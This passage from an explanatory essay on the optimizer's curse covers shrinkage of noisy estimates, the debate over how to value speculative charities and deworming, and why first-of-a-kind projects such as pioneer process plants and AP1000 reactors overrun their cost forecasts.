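The conclusion in the charity example reverses if the two groups differ in how widely their true values vary, rather than their errors. Suppose every charity has an error spread of 100, but the true values come from two unlabeled groups with standard deviations of 50 and 200. The estimates are distributed exactly as before, so the evaluator would see the same kind of list. But an extreme estimate is now a sign that the charity belongs to the group with widely varying true values, where the true value averages 80% of the estimate. The expected true value is 139 lives instead of 86 at an estimate of 225, and 260 instead of 80 at an estimate of 340.

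This effect is stronger when true values are long-tailed, which is why the evaluator in titotal's later experiments chose much better when a few charities were far better than the rest.

If true values and errors both have long tails, the one with the longer tail matters most. Denrell and colleagues found that as performance rose, average skill eventually fell when skill followed a bell curve and lasting luck followed the t-distribution, but it kept rising when both followed the t-distribution. They conjecture that the decline requires luck to have a longer tail than skill, though they have no proof for skill that varies continuously. When true values and errors have the same distribution, half of any estimate is real on average, however high it is. With long tails, though, this average is misleading because a huge estimate is usually either almost entirely real or almost entirely error.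 One very rare event is far more likely than two moderately rare ones adding up to the same total.

When an estimate is very high, a decision maker has to judge whether an option that good is more likely than an error that large. The answer depends on the field. Denrell and colleagues point out that someone who averages 15 seconds over 100 meters will never run it in under 10 by luck, while a stock trader with no special ability might have a spectacular year. If a stopwatch shows the runner finishing in 9 seconds, the most likely explanation is a faulty stopwatch. A report that one book sold a thousand times as many copies as a typical book is much easier to believe, because some books do sell that many.

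## Shrinking estimates toward a prior, and the dispute over speculative charities

Someone who reads 9 seconds on the stopwatch doubts it because of their prior, which is what they already know about how fast people run. *Shrinkage* combines the estimate with the prior, giving the estimate less weight when its errors are larger. With the right prior, shrinkage removes the optimizer's curse and stops noisy options from ranking first more often than they should. Since 2011, people who compare charities have argued about whether anyone can supply the right prior for the least understood causes.

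### The formula

Suppose the commuter has tried many shortcuts over the years. On average they saved her nothing, and their true savings had a standard deviation of 3 minutes. She then tries a new one on four mornings and gets an estimate of 9 minutes, with an error spread of 3. If true savings and errors both follow bell curves, her best guess is a weighted average:

adjusted value = αV + (1 − α)m, where α = 1/(1 + σ²/τ²)

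Here V is the estimate, m is the prior's mean, σ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error, and τ is the standard deviation of true values among comparable options. A general rule for combining independent pieces of information weights each piece by 1 divided by its variance, so the estimate gets 1/σ², the prior gets 1/τ², and α is the estimate's share of the total weight.

For the commuter, σ and τ are both 3, so α is 0.5 and the adjusted value is 4.5 minutes. If the average of 9 had come from 36 mornings, the error spread would be 1, α would be 0.9 and the adjusted value would be 8.1.

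If the prior is right, the winner's adjusted value is correct on average. Options with an adjusted value of 100 are worth 100 on average, and picking the highest adjusted value doesn't change this, because the choice uses only information the formula has already taken into account. When titotal applied the formula to 30 simulated charities with equal error spreads, the evaluator was as likely to underrate the top charity as to overrate it.

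### Which options lose the most

If all the options have the same prior and the same error spread, shrinkage lowers the high estimates without changing the ranking. It can change the ranking when the error spreads differ.

In titotal's two-group example, α is 1/(1 + 50²/100²), or 0.8, for the well-evidenced charities and 1/(1 + 200²/100²), or 0.2, for the speculative ones. A speculative charity therefore needs an estimate four times as high to rank equally with a well-evidenced one.

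With this correction, the evaluator usually picks a well-evidenced charity instead of a speculative one, and chooses the better of the two groups' leading charities about 75% of the time, up from about 30%. Average lives saved per million dollars rise from about 89 to about 157. Ignoring the speculative charities would save 155, so nearly all the gain comes from no longer being misled by errors in their estimates.

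Because α depends on the ratio of σ to τ, a large error spread alone does not justify a large discount. The next table keeps the speculative charities' error spread at 200 and changes only how much their true values vary. The last column gives the estimate a speculative charity needs to match a well-evidenced charity whose estimate of 200 lives the formula adjusts to 160.

| Standard deviation of speculative charities' true values | α | Estimate needed to match |
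|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.06 | 2,720 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 800 |
| 150 | 0.36 | 444 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 320 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 200 |

In the last row, the speculative charities' errors are four times as large as the well-evidenced charities', but their true values also vary four times as much, so their estimates need no extra discount. If the standard deviation of their true values were about 150 lives, the two groups would deserve first place equally often. Whether an evaluator should usually fund speculative charities can therefore depend on whether that standard deviation is 100 lives or 200.

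The prior's average also affects the adjusted value, most strongly for noisy options. When α is 0.2, the prior gets 80% of the weight. A speculative charity with an estimate of 500 then has an adjusted value of 100 if the average charity of its kind saves nobody, and 180 if the average one saves 100. The same change would raise the adjusted value of a well-evidenced charity, with an α of 0.8, by only 20.

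### Correcting twice

Some estimates already include a sound prior, and shrinking them again makes them worse. Suppose the raw estimates are 150 lives for a well-evidenced charity and 700 for a speculative one. The formula shrinks these to 120 and 140, so the speculative charity is the better choice. If a colleague mistakes the adjusted figures for raw estimates and applies the formula again, they become 96 and 28, and the colleague wrongly chooses the well-evidenced charity.

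An analyst therefore has to know how each estimate was produced. As titotal points out, the right discount also shrinks if a charity evaluator checks its leading candidates more carefully and corrects the mistakes it finds, because the remaining errors are smaller.

### A better choice or a truer number

Shrinkage can make an estimate more accurate without leading to a better choice. *Valuing Winners* compares ways to correct the results of experiments that test several treatments, and the best method depends on the decision maker's goal.

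Suppose the treatment with the highest estimate is estimated at 12 but is really worth 8, while the best treatment is really worth 9. The estimate is 4 above the chosen treatment's true value and 3 above the best treatment's. The difference of 1 is the regret, the value lost by not choosing the best treatment. Lowering the estimate to 8 corrects the forecast, but the regret stays at 1 unless the correction changes which treatment is chosen.

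In simulations with two treatments, the raw averages worked best for minimizing regret, but *cross-fitting* gave the least biased forecasts when the treatments were equally good or differed moderately. Cross-fitting splits the data in half, picks the winner from one half and estimates its value from the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results. The forecast is fair because the errors that helped a treatment win don't enter its estimate.

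However, holding back data makes the choice itself less reliable. Suppose an experiment has 50 people on each of two treatments, and the true difference between the treatments is a fifth of the standard deviation of individual results. The formula in *Valuing Winners* gives about a 16% chance of picking the worse treatment using all the data, and a 24% chance using half.

These simulations gave each treatment about the same number of people, so the errors were about equally large, and a correction was unlikely to improve the ranking. With only two treatments, shrinking both toward their midpoint cannot reverse their order. But comparing well-evidenced and speculative charities fairly requires correcting their estimates by different amounts, which can change their order.

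A more accurate estimate also helps when the decision maker can reject every option. If the winning treatment in the example costs 10 to introduce, the raw estimate of 12 would justify going ahead, but the true value is 8, so introducing it would result in a loss.

### Estimating the prior from the list

An analyst with many comparable options can estimate the prior from the estimates themselves. If the variance of the errors is known, subtracting it from the variance of the estimates gives the variance of the true values. *Valuing Winners* includes a version of this method that uses the average of all the treatments as the prior's average. The method works best with many treatments, because with few the estimated variance is unreliable and the method can underrate a treatment that is far better than the others.

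Companies that run many experiments are well placed to use such methods. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) tested a form of shrinkage in simulations and on real experiments at Meta. Their method reduced bias more than existing methods, even when the data substantially violated its assumptions.

The subtraction is much less reliable for speculative charities. The variance of their estimates should be 50,000 (200² + 100²), and subtracting the error variance of 40,000 should leave 10,000. But a variance measured from only 15 charities has a standard deviation of about 19,000, so about a third of the time the subtraction would give a negative number, as if the charities' true values didn't vary at all. This would almost never happen for the 15 well-evidenced charities, where the subtraction is 12,500 minus 2,500. The estimate of the prior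 therefore becomes less reliable as the correction grows. An evaluator could use the standard deviation of 100 from the well-evidenced group, but only by assuming that speculative charities vary by the same amount.

Overestimating the spread of true values leaves some of the curse in place. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) argues that this is the usual mistake, because people who know little about a group of options tend to assume a wide range of values. Suppose titotal's evaluator believes that the speculative charities' true values have a standard deviation of 200 when it is really 100. The evaluator then uses an α of 0.5 instead of 0.2, picks a speculative charity about 69% of the time, and saves about 120 lives, compared with 157 with the right prior and 89 with no correction.

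Guessing too low a standard deviation can also lead to worse choices. If the standard deviation were 200, choosing the best-looking speculative charity would save about 245 lives on average, while always choosing a well-evidenced charity would save 155.

### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

The dispute over charities began with donors who multiplied rough guesses and gave to whichever charity had the highest result. Some argued that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best to support, because the stakes are so large that any imaginable chance of success would outweigh everything else. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few, replied in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011).

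Karnofsky's informal objections came first, and he trusted them more than the mathematics. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If they took the guess literally, they would have a reason to let the child drown. Taking estimates literally would also give charities a reason to promote a promising program and publish nothing that might lower its estimate. Karnofsky also noticed that noisy options have an advantage. People's estimates of how much good they can do for strangers probably vary more than their estimates for people they know, so the highest estimates will tend to concern people they know little about.

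His simplest example is a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The beer-rating website BeerAdvocate dealt with the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews, each at the site's average score of 3.66, to each beer's real ones. This method would give the new restaurant 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

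Adding imaginary reviews is a form of shrinkage. Ten is the right number if the variance among reviews of a single beer is ten times the variance in quality among beers. A site with millions of reviews could measure both variances, though Karnofsky thought it unclear how anyone could justify ten rather than 1 or 100. He recalled that when BeerAdvocate reduced its number, lesser-known beers overtook the mainstream beers that had dominated the list. No comparable data exist for charities. A program that treats children for parasitic worms could be compared with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charities, and nobody knows the average for any of these groups.

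Karnofsky then applied the formula to *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens to harm an enormous number of people unless someone hands over a few dollars. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the number is so large that even a tiny chance of the threat being real seems to justify paying. Karnofsky set the prior's average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. He assumed that the estimated value of paying, X, was so rough that its error also had a standard deviation of X. The formula then gives an adjusted value of X/(X² + 1), which is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.01 when X is 100. Once X exceeds 1, larger claims therefore receive lower adjusted values.

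Common forms of caution reduce an estimate far less than the formula does. Someone who is 99.99% sure that a claim of a million is baseless might still value it at 100, whereas the formula gives one millionth.

The result depends on assuming that the error grows as fast as the claim. If the spread of the error stayed at 10, raising the estimate from 10 to 1,000 would raise the adjusted value from 0.1 to 9.9. The assumption is reasonable for a stranger who can name whatever number they like, but less so for a program whose estimate rises because researchers found that more people have the disease it treats.

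Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to highly effective charities, replied in the comments. He agreed that donors should shrink estimates and wrote that his organization already did so informally. He saw no conflict between shrinking estimates and choosing the highest expected value, if people calculate it correctly. But he disagreed about the shape of the prior, which he thought was very different from a bell curve in cases like the mugging.

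Another commenter, David Barry, calculated how much the prior's spread could matter. He started from a published estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, saved a life for about $100, and assumed that only one in 20 charities working on the disease would do as well. If the middle 95% of those charities differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, a typical one would save a life for about $260. If they differed by a factor of 10,000, the figure would be about $4,500. Barry thought that Giving What We Can's view was closer to the first assumption and GiveWell's to the second, and that this was the main disagreement between them.

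### GiveWell and deworming

GiveWell has to decide how far to trust a surprising estimate of the benefits of deworming. The pills are cheap, and their immediate health benefits appear to be small. The case for them rests mostly on long-term follow-ups of one trial in Kenya, which found that people treated as children earned about 10% more as adults.

GiveWell multiplies this effect by 0.13, which it calls a replicability adjustment. *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* explains that GiveWell's prior was that deworming might plausibly raise income by about 1%. The trial moved its best guess only to about 1.4%, which is 13% of the measured effect.

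GiveWell did this informally, but the formula shows how much skepticism its adjustment implies. Moving from 1% to 1.4% after an estimate of about 10% implies an α of roughly 0.04, as if the trial's error spread were about five times the spread of the prior. The factor of 0.13 applies only to this result. If the trial had found an effect of 20%, the same prior and α would give about 1.8%, a factor of 0.09.

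No other trial had measured the same effect, so analysts have built priors from indirect evidence. One working document, *Deworming replicability adjustment (JS)*, takes deworming's effects on nutrition, cognition and years of schooling and converts each into income. The charity adviser SoGive made its own version in *Mass Deworming Replicability Adjustment* (2022), using evidence on weight gain, schooling and IQ.

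Critics have urged GiveWell to deal with the optimizer's curse more systematically. Noah Haber won a $20,000 prize in a contest that GiveWell held for criticism of its work. He argued that its rankings favored uncertain programs, and proposed ranking programs by a cautious figure, such as the 20th percentile of each program's possible cost-effectiveness. GiveWell declined in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023), for several reasons:

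- Its models already include skeptical adjustments, so a further discount on the final figure would penalize uncertain programs such as deworming twice.
- Its staff find it easier to judge whether an effect on income is plausible than whether a program's overall cost-effectiveness is.
- A single discount at the end would leave implausible inputs in the model, where mistakes would be harder to notice.

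The size of the adjustments depends on the evidence. GiveWell takes the measured effect of seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value, because several good trials found similar effects. It reduces the estimated effect of vitamin A supplements by about a quarter. It also uses estimates of disease rates from statistical models that already include priors.

If every input is GiveWell's best guess after combining evidence with a sound prior, and the errors in the inputs are unrelated, the final figure needs no further correction. titotal doubts that the first condition holds. He argues that GiveWell seems to treat each program in isolation, so a program that remains far more uncertain than another after equal scrutiny may still have an unfair advantage. He approves of GiveWell's fund for top charities because it is limited to programs supported by many randomized trials, and the curse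 has little effect when errors are small.

GiveWell also found cases where it had taken noisy data at face value. It estimated mosquitoes' resistance to the insecticide on bed nets by averaging each country's test results, which in many countries ranged from 0% to 100% of mosquitoes killed. Based on these averages, it cut the estimated benefit of nets by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighboring Nigeria. The noise probably hurt Chad's estimate instead of helping it, and GiveWell concluded that it may have been sending too little money there and should pull each country's figure toward a regional average.

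GiveWell can't check most of these adjustments, because nobody observes the true effect of deworming on income. It acknowledges that a factor of 0.13 could be too low or too high.

### Priors for causes with no track record

Some people saw shrinkage as a complete solution. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, called the remedy "rather straightforward". Chris Smith, who had been mainly responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses (and is not the Smith of Smith and Winkler), disagreed in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019).

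He accepted that shrinkage works for an organization with plenty of data on both its past estimates and the results. But few charitable programs have had their impact measured, and many of the causes that interest donors are new. He called shrinkage in such cases a "wrong-way reduction", a term he borrowed from the writer David Chapman, because getting the missing data is harder than the problem shrinkage is meant to solve.

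Smith's example of a missing probability is the chance that people will develop whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) in his lifetime. He might first say 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settle on 1 in 1,000. A ranking that uses this number could change completely if he settled on one of the others.

Smith writes that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution," and assuming that all possibilities are equally likely doesn't always help. It works for someone who knows that a friend is at a coffee shop one block away but doesn't know in which direction. It could be dangerous for a health program that plans to hand out three times the tested dose of a vitamin when nobody knows how the effect changes with the dose.

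Smith also criticized Karnofsky's solution of relying on a prior that the brain forms instinctively from a great deal of experience. Karnofsky preferred this to a formula, which he thought would leave out too much. Smith argued that anyone who really has a prior can draw it and do the calculation. In his view, anyone who can't is using ordinary judgment, and calling that judgment Bayesian makes it sound more reliable than it is.

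One reply to Smith is that people can't act without a prior. Smith quotes Nate Soares, then the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that people must turn all uncertainty into degrees of belief before they can act on it. For example, a donor who prefers a well-evidenced charity estimated at 200 lives to a speculative one estimated at 800 is acting as if α were no more than 0.2 for the speculative one, assuming a prior average of 0. Smith rejects Soares's premise because people can decide without using probabilities, and some cautious rules need no prior. But a rule without a stated prior can discount speculative options by too much or too little without showing the size of the error.

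titotal's reply concerns error. He argues that replacing a calculation with a gut feeling doesn't remove the curse, because gut feelings have errors of their own and people still choose the option that feels best. He agrees with Smith about the practical difficulty, and warns that a badly chosen correction could make things worse.

A decision maker who can't settle on one prior can still check which choices depend on it. In the earlier table, a speculative charity with an estimate of 300 loses to the well-evidenced one for every prior standard deviation up to 200, and one with an estimate of 3,000 wins in every row. The decision maker needs a more precise prior only for estimates between those two.

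Smith and Karnofsky largely agree in practice. Both put more trust in conclusions that several different lines of evidence support. Smith's example is bed nets. Randomized trials show that they reduce deaths, malaria tends to decline where people distribute them, and separate studies support each step from killing mosquitoes to preventing illness. The formula supports this advice, since averaging four independent estimates that each have an error spread of 200 reduces the spread to 100, which raises α for a speculative charity from 0.2 to 0.5. Four estimates that rely on the same doubtful assumption would raise α much less.

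### Could a few enormous successes justify speculative giving?

Under a bell-curve prior, charities hundreds of times better than usual are practically impossible. Ord objected that some health programs save as much money as they cost, so there is no upper limit to how much good they do per dollar. If true values are long-tailed, an extreme estimate is more believable and should be shrunk less, which could favor speculative causes.

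Karnofsky's method can also use a prior in which charities differ by multiples instead of by fixed amounts. The formula then applies to the number of zeros in the multiple. Suppose causes usually differ from the typical one by a factor of about ten, and estimates are usually off by about the same factor, so α is 0.5. If a cause appears to be a million times as good as a typical one, the formula turns six zeros into three, and the best guess is that the cause is about a thousand times as good.

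That conclusion depends on the errors staying within a factor of ten or so. If an estimate of a million could easily be wrong by a factor of a million, α falls to 1/37 and the best guess is that the cause is only about 1.5 times as good as a typical one. Large errors are likely in this kind of estimate. GiveWell's models multiply the size of a problem by the effect of a program and divide by its cost, and estimates for speculative causes often multiply several guesses together. The errors in the guesses multiply too, so they can have as long a tail as the true values.

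For long tails to favor speculative causes, they would also have to be longer there than among well-evidenced causes. If both groups contain a few enormous successes, a careful evaluator is more likely to recognize one in the well-evidenced group. The best evidence would be a record of how similar bets have turned out, which is one reason Smith recommends funding some work with quickly measurable results.

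## Why first-of-a-kind projects overrun their forecasts by more

Builders of large projects have a record that charities usually lack: a cost estimate written before they start and the actual cost when they finish. A *first-of-a-kind project* uses technology or a design that nobody has yet built commercially, so its engineers have few earlier prices to go by and its estimate is likely to be noisy. If noise helps such projects win approval, they should exceed their estimates by more than ordinary projects do. They usually do, but noise is only one of several possible reasons.

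### Approving projects on unbiased estimates

In the 1980s, overruns on private first-of-a-kind projects were almost as common and as large as those on American defense contracts, which often went to a single supplier that could pass on its costs. In *Sample Selection and Cost Underestimation Bias in Pioneer Projects*, Quirk and Terasawa (1986) set incentives aside and considered a company that estimates its costs without bias. Companies reject or abandon projects that look too expensive, so the projects they build tend to be ones whose costs they underestimated. Completed projects would then overrun on average, for the same reason that the optimizer's curse makes a top-ranked option disappointing.

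Suppose a company considers many projects that would each cost $100 million, and its board approves any project with an estimate of $100 million or less. The estimates are unbiased and their errors follow a bell curve. If the errors have a standard deviation of $10 million, the approved estimates average $92 million, and the approved projects cost about 9% more than the board expected. If the standard deviation is $40 million, the approved estimates average $68 million and the overrun is 47%. In both cases the board rejects half the projects. On average, the rejected estimates are too high by as much as the approved ones are too low, but nobody discovers those errors because the rejected projects are never built.

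Suppose instead that the projects differ in their true cost. Each is worth $100 million when finished, but half cost $80 million and half cost $120 million, so the board should approve only the cheaper half. The next table compares familiar projects, whose forecast errors have a spread of $10 million, with first-of-a-kind projects, whose errors have a spread of $40 million.

| | Familiar | First-of-a-kind |
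|---|---|---|
| Chance of approving a project that costs $80 million | 98% | 69% |
| Chance of approving a project that costs $120 million | 2% | 31% |
| Average estimate of approved projects | $80 million | $64 million |
| Average true cost of approved projects | $81 million | $92 million |
| Overrun on all approved projects together | 1% | 44% |
| Share of approved projects that overrun | 52% | 81% |

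The board still approves half of each group. If money were short and the board approved only projects estimated at $70 million or less, it would approve 25% of the first-of-a-kind projects and 8% of the familiar ones, although both groups have the same true costs.

Quirk and Terasawa prove that under a mathematical condition called monotonicity, approved projects overrun on average. Under a stronger version, they prove that the overrun grows with a project's riskiness. Some such condition is necessary because selection can cause overruns only if the estimates influence the decision. If a government has decided to build a new submarine whatever it costs, selection doesn't distort an unbiased estimate, and the submarine is as likely to cost less than its estimate as more.

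An earlier version of the paper, *The Winner's Curse and Cost Estimation Bias in Pioneer Projects* (1984), gives another reason for overruns that doesn't depend on selection. The most accurate way to estimate a project's cost is from the bottom up, by adding the costs of its parts. According to the paper, this method leaves out the value of information, so its estimates are too low. This bias is certain to grow with uncertainty only under rather strict assumptions about how construction works.

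### RAND's record of 44 plants

The Pioneer Plants Study, by the American research institute RAND, is an unusually detailed record of how such estimates turn out. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) collected confidential data from 34 companies on 44 plants in the United States and Canada for *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*. Most of the plants made chemicals or refined oil or minerals, and they tended to use more new technology than usual. The sample also included a few standard plants for comparison.

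The researchers had 106 usable cost estimates for 40 of the plants. They converted the estimates to constant dollars and removed the effects of strikes, bad weather, new regulations and changes in what the plant was meant to produce. They then sorted them into five classes, from rough figures made during research to detailed ones made when the engineering was complete.

| Class of estimate | Range engineers usually expected | Average in the study | Range within one standard deviation | Number of estimates |
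|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (during research) | 60–140% of final cost | 49% | 27–72% | 7 |
| 1 | 70–130% | 62% | 40–85% | 18 |
| 2 | 80–120% | 78% | 63–92% | 30 |
| 3 | 90–110% | 83% | 71–95% | 27 |
| 4 (engineering complete) | 95–105% | 93% | 85–101% | 24 |

The earliest estimates averaged less than half the final cost, though engineers had expected the errors to go in both directions. The classes of estimate with the most scatter were also the furthest below the final cost, which fits Quirk and Terasawa's prediction. It also fits a simpler explanation, that engineers discover more things to pay for as they work on a design.

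Merrow and colleagues found that outside causes such as inflation, regulation and bad luck together accounted for only about a quarter of the average underestimate, though companies often blamed them.

The rest was largely predictable. Merrow and colleagues fitted an equation for the estimate as a fraction of the final cost. It starts at 1.12 and changes with the features of the plant and the estimate:

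- It falls by 0.03 for every 10% of the estimated cost that goes to technology unproven in commercial use.
- It falls by 0.02 for each point on a scale from 0 to 5 that measures trouble with chemical impurities during development.
- It falls by 0.01 for each step in the production process, since a complex plant has more parts to overlook.
- It falls by 0.04 for each point on a scale of project definition, which runs from 2 for a plant with a well-studied site and finished engineering to 8 for one with neither. If the process is still in research and development, it falls by 0.06 per point.
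- It rises by 0.01 for every 10 percentage points on a short checklist of items that the estimate includes, such as land and spare parts.

These features explain 83% of the variation among the estimates, and a planner can measure all of them early in a project.

Suppose a company estimates that each of two plants will cost $100 million. Both have five production steps, a definition score of 6 and an average checklist score. One uses proven technology and has had no trouble with impurities. The equation predicts that its estimate is 86% of the final cost, which implies a final cost of about $116 million. The other plant would spend half its budget on unproven technology that is still in research, and it scores 4 for impurities. The equation predicts that its estimate is only 49% of the final cost, which implies about $204 million.

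If the estimate for the proven plant had been $120 million, its predicted final cost would be $139 million. The company would choose the new technology to save an estimated $20 million and end up paying $65 million more. Merrow and colleagues warn that conventional estimates will routinely overstate the advantages of advanced technology.

New plants also produced less than their owners had planned. Financial analyses usually assume that a plant will run at 85% to 95% of its design capacity. Of the 43 plants with production data, 22 were still below 85% in the second six months after startup, and almost a quarter produced no more than half their design capacity. The best predictors of poor output were new technology and the processing of solid materials.

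Low output adds to the effect of high construction costs. A plant that costs 28% more than estimated and runs at 63% of capacity instead of 90% has a capital cost per unit of output 83% above forecast. These figures are typical of the sample, in which the average estimate was 78% of the final cost and the average plant ran at about 63% of capacity in its seventh to ninth months. A company that ranks projects by expected profit relies on forecasts of both cost and output, so a large error in either can put a plant at the top of the ranking.

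The study has two limitations that bear on the cause of the overruns. Companies chose which plants to submit, although RAND asked them not to choose a plant just because it had gone wrong. The study also included only plants that companies had decided to build, so the data can't show whether estimates for rejected plants were too low as well. Merrow and colleagues warn against using their equation on estimates that already allow for its results, which would be the same mistake as shrinking an estimate twice.

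### Later reactors of the same design

Later copies of a new plant design should be cheaper and faster to build if part of the first plant's overrun came from doing something for the first time. If selection were the only cause of the overrun, later copies would cost as much to build as the first.

The AP1000, a large nuclear reactor designed by Westinghouse, provides a partial test. Construction of the first eight began at Vogtle in Georgia, V.C. Summer in South Carolina, and Sanmen and Haiyang in China. The two Vogtle reactors, the second of which was completed in 2024, went far over budget and schedule, and the project continued through a major bankruptcy. Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026) report in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* that recent reactors in the United States, France, Finland and Britain have often taken more than twice the money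 and time originally estimated.

China's first AP1000 reactors took almost as long to build as Vogtle, so slow first builds were not limited to the United States. China began a second series of 11 reactors, including two of a larger variant, in 2019. Spangler, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared the two series in *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* and found that the second reached the same construction milestones in 48% less time on average. The variance in those times fell by 60%, which suggests that forecasts for later reactors should also have smaller errors.

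This evidence suggests that going first takes extra time. Any forecast for the first reactors that assumed an experienced builder's pace would have left that time out. However, the comparison doesn't cover money, and ten of the 11 later reactors were still under construction when Spangler and colleagues wrote.

They also projected costs for future American plants with two AP1000 reactors each. In their moderate scenario, the second plant would cost $10,000 per kilowatt of capacity, the third $7,800 and the fourth $6,200. They call these figures preliminary and academic, and not a basis for investment. They write that they hope to change the narrative about the cost of new nuclear power in the United States, which is a reason to suspect that the figures are low. The next American plant would be the first in years, and its cost estimate could have the same errors as Vogtle's.

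Forsyth and colleagues modeled the cost difference between a typical American reactor completed in 1987 and a well-run one. They attributed 48% of the extra cost to rework, 30% to low productivity, 18% to financing and 4% to late supplies. These shares depend on their assumptions, but the importance of rework fits the experience of recent Western projects, which have started construction with much of the detailed design unfinished. An estimate based on an unfinished design can't include the cost of correcting mistakes that nobody has found yet.

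### Projects that managers consider unique

A project's estimate can also be noisy because its planners ignore what others have learned. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) asked the managers of 219 completed information technology projects to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others.

Among the 167 projects with cost data, each additional point on the scale was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher. The difference was greater for extreme overruns, those of 76% or more. A project its manager rated 10 had a 37% risk of one, compared with 1% for a project rated 1. The ratings had no significant relationship with delays or missed benefits, but fewer projects had data on those.

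Few if any of the projects were unique. The researchers looked for precedents for the 59 projects rated 7 or higher and found similar projects in the same organization or industry every time. One manager at a logistics company gave his project the highest possible score because nobody had used its warehouse software in the Czech Republic before, but his company was already running the same software in nearly 1,000 other places.

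Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that managers who think their project is unique don't learn from others and therefore underestimate its cost. But the managers answered after their projects had ended, and someone whose budget has doubled may see the project as exceptional. The researchers acknowledge that their statistics can't rule this out, but they argue against it because the "unique" projects also had more unknowns in the design and more changes in their requirements. Those differences also suggest that some of these projects really were harder to estimate, even though none was the first of its kind.

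A story from the same paper shows how planners can get a rough prior for something that has almost no track record. A Swedish official had to estimate the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear power stations, which no country had yet done as a planned program. He asked Flyvbjerg for help, but Flyvbjerg at first replied that he had no relevant data. The official noticed that the overrun risk consultants had given him was lower than the risk for ordinary roads and railways, so he rejected their figure and used the record of transport projects as a minimum.

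### Honest errors, optimism and lies

Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, report that 86% of the large transport projects in their data cost more than budgeted, and that the average overrun across all the projects was 28%. They argue that most overruns don't come from honest mistakes, because honest mistakes would produce about as many overestimates as underestimates. They attribute the imbalance to optimism, which makes planners overlook problems, and to deliberate understatement, which helps projects win funding.

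One American planner admitted to repeatedly lowering cost figures and raising passenger forecasts to please an elected official who was competing for a federal grant. Another said that planners often know a budget is too low, but that high costs reduce the chances of national funding. Flyvbjerg (2013) argues in *Survival of the Un-fittest* that the worst projects win as a result, because the ones made to look best on paper have the highest overruns.

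Honest errors don't balance out among approved projects if anyone uses the estimates to choose them. In the table of familiar and first-of-a-kind projects, 81% of the approved first-of-a-kind projects overrun, although nobody has lied or been optimistic. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, prove that this happens whenever forecasts are unbiased and a better forecast makes approval more likely, even if chance or politics also affects the decision. They also prove that a stricter approval rule makes the average error of the approved projects larger. A government that responds to overruns by demanding a higher forecast return will therefore see larger errors on average, although the projects it builds will be better on average.

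To find out how large the effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail projects from a Swedish national plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects with the highest estimated ratio of benefits to costs. Costs overran by an average of about 15% when the error spread was 30%, and about 30% when it was 50%. When they enlarged the list tenfold by copying it and selected a tenth of the projects, an error spread of 40% produced cost errors of almost 40%. The average overruns in 21 published studies ranged from 0% to 50%, so selection alone could account for most of them if errors are that large.

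Choosing by the estimates was still far better than choosing at random in these simulations, even with large errors.

Eliasson and Fosgerau write that they can refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and they don't claim that planners are honest. They also suggest a test that uses only completed projects. If selection is at work and errors are added to true values, the projects that turn out worst should have had the most inflated forecasts. Dishonest promoters would produce the same pattern, though, because a bad project needs a bigger lie to get approved. The test could therefore provide evidence against selection, but finding this pattern would not rule out deception.

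Selection can explain an overrun only to the extent that the estimate affected the decision. Eliasson and Fosgerau cite some studies of road planning that found little or no link between a project's estimated benefits and costs and its chances of approval, and others that found one. But they consider it safe to assume that cost nearly always matters, because money is scarce. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that officials have often committed to a project long before the formal decision to build it. In those cases, the budget at the formal decision may have had little influence, although it could still contain mistakes from an earlier estimate.

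The cost of a first-of-a-kind project may be easier to understate deliberately, because skeptics have no similar project to compare it with. But deliberate understatement can't easily explain everything in the RAND data. The companies in that study were mostly spending their own money, and Merrow and colleagues expected them to have much less room for deliberate understatement than government contractors have. It can still happen in companies, since an engineer who wants a new process adopted, or an outside firm selling it, has a reason to make it look cheap.

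Unfinished designs better explain the overruns at these plants. Merrow and colleagues write that many costs can't appear in an early estimate because they don't yet exist. A process that works in the laboratory may turn out to need an extra cleaning step, or vessels made of a more expensive alloy to withstand its pressure and temperature. Such discoveries usually add to the cost. An engineer who prices only what is on the drawings will therefore tend to estimate too low, even if their only optimistic assumption is that the drawings are complete.

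Each explanation requires a different correction. If all the estimates for a type of project are too low by about the same proportion, a planner can raise them by a fixed percentage. As Eliasson and Fosgerau point out, this helps in choosing between projects only if different types receive different increases. Adding 16% to the estimates for proven plants and 104% to those for unproven ones, as in the two-plant example, can reverse a ranking. If the estimates are unbiased across all candidates and too low on average only for the approved ones, raising every estimate would make the average candidate look too expensive, and the remedy is instead to shrink the estimates toward a prior.

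### How much selection could explain

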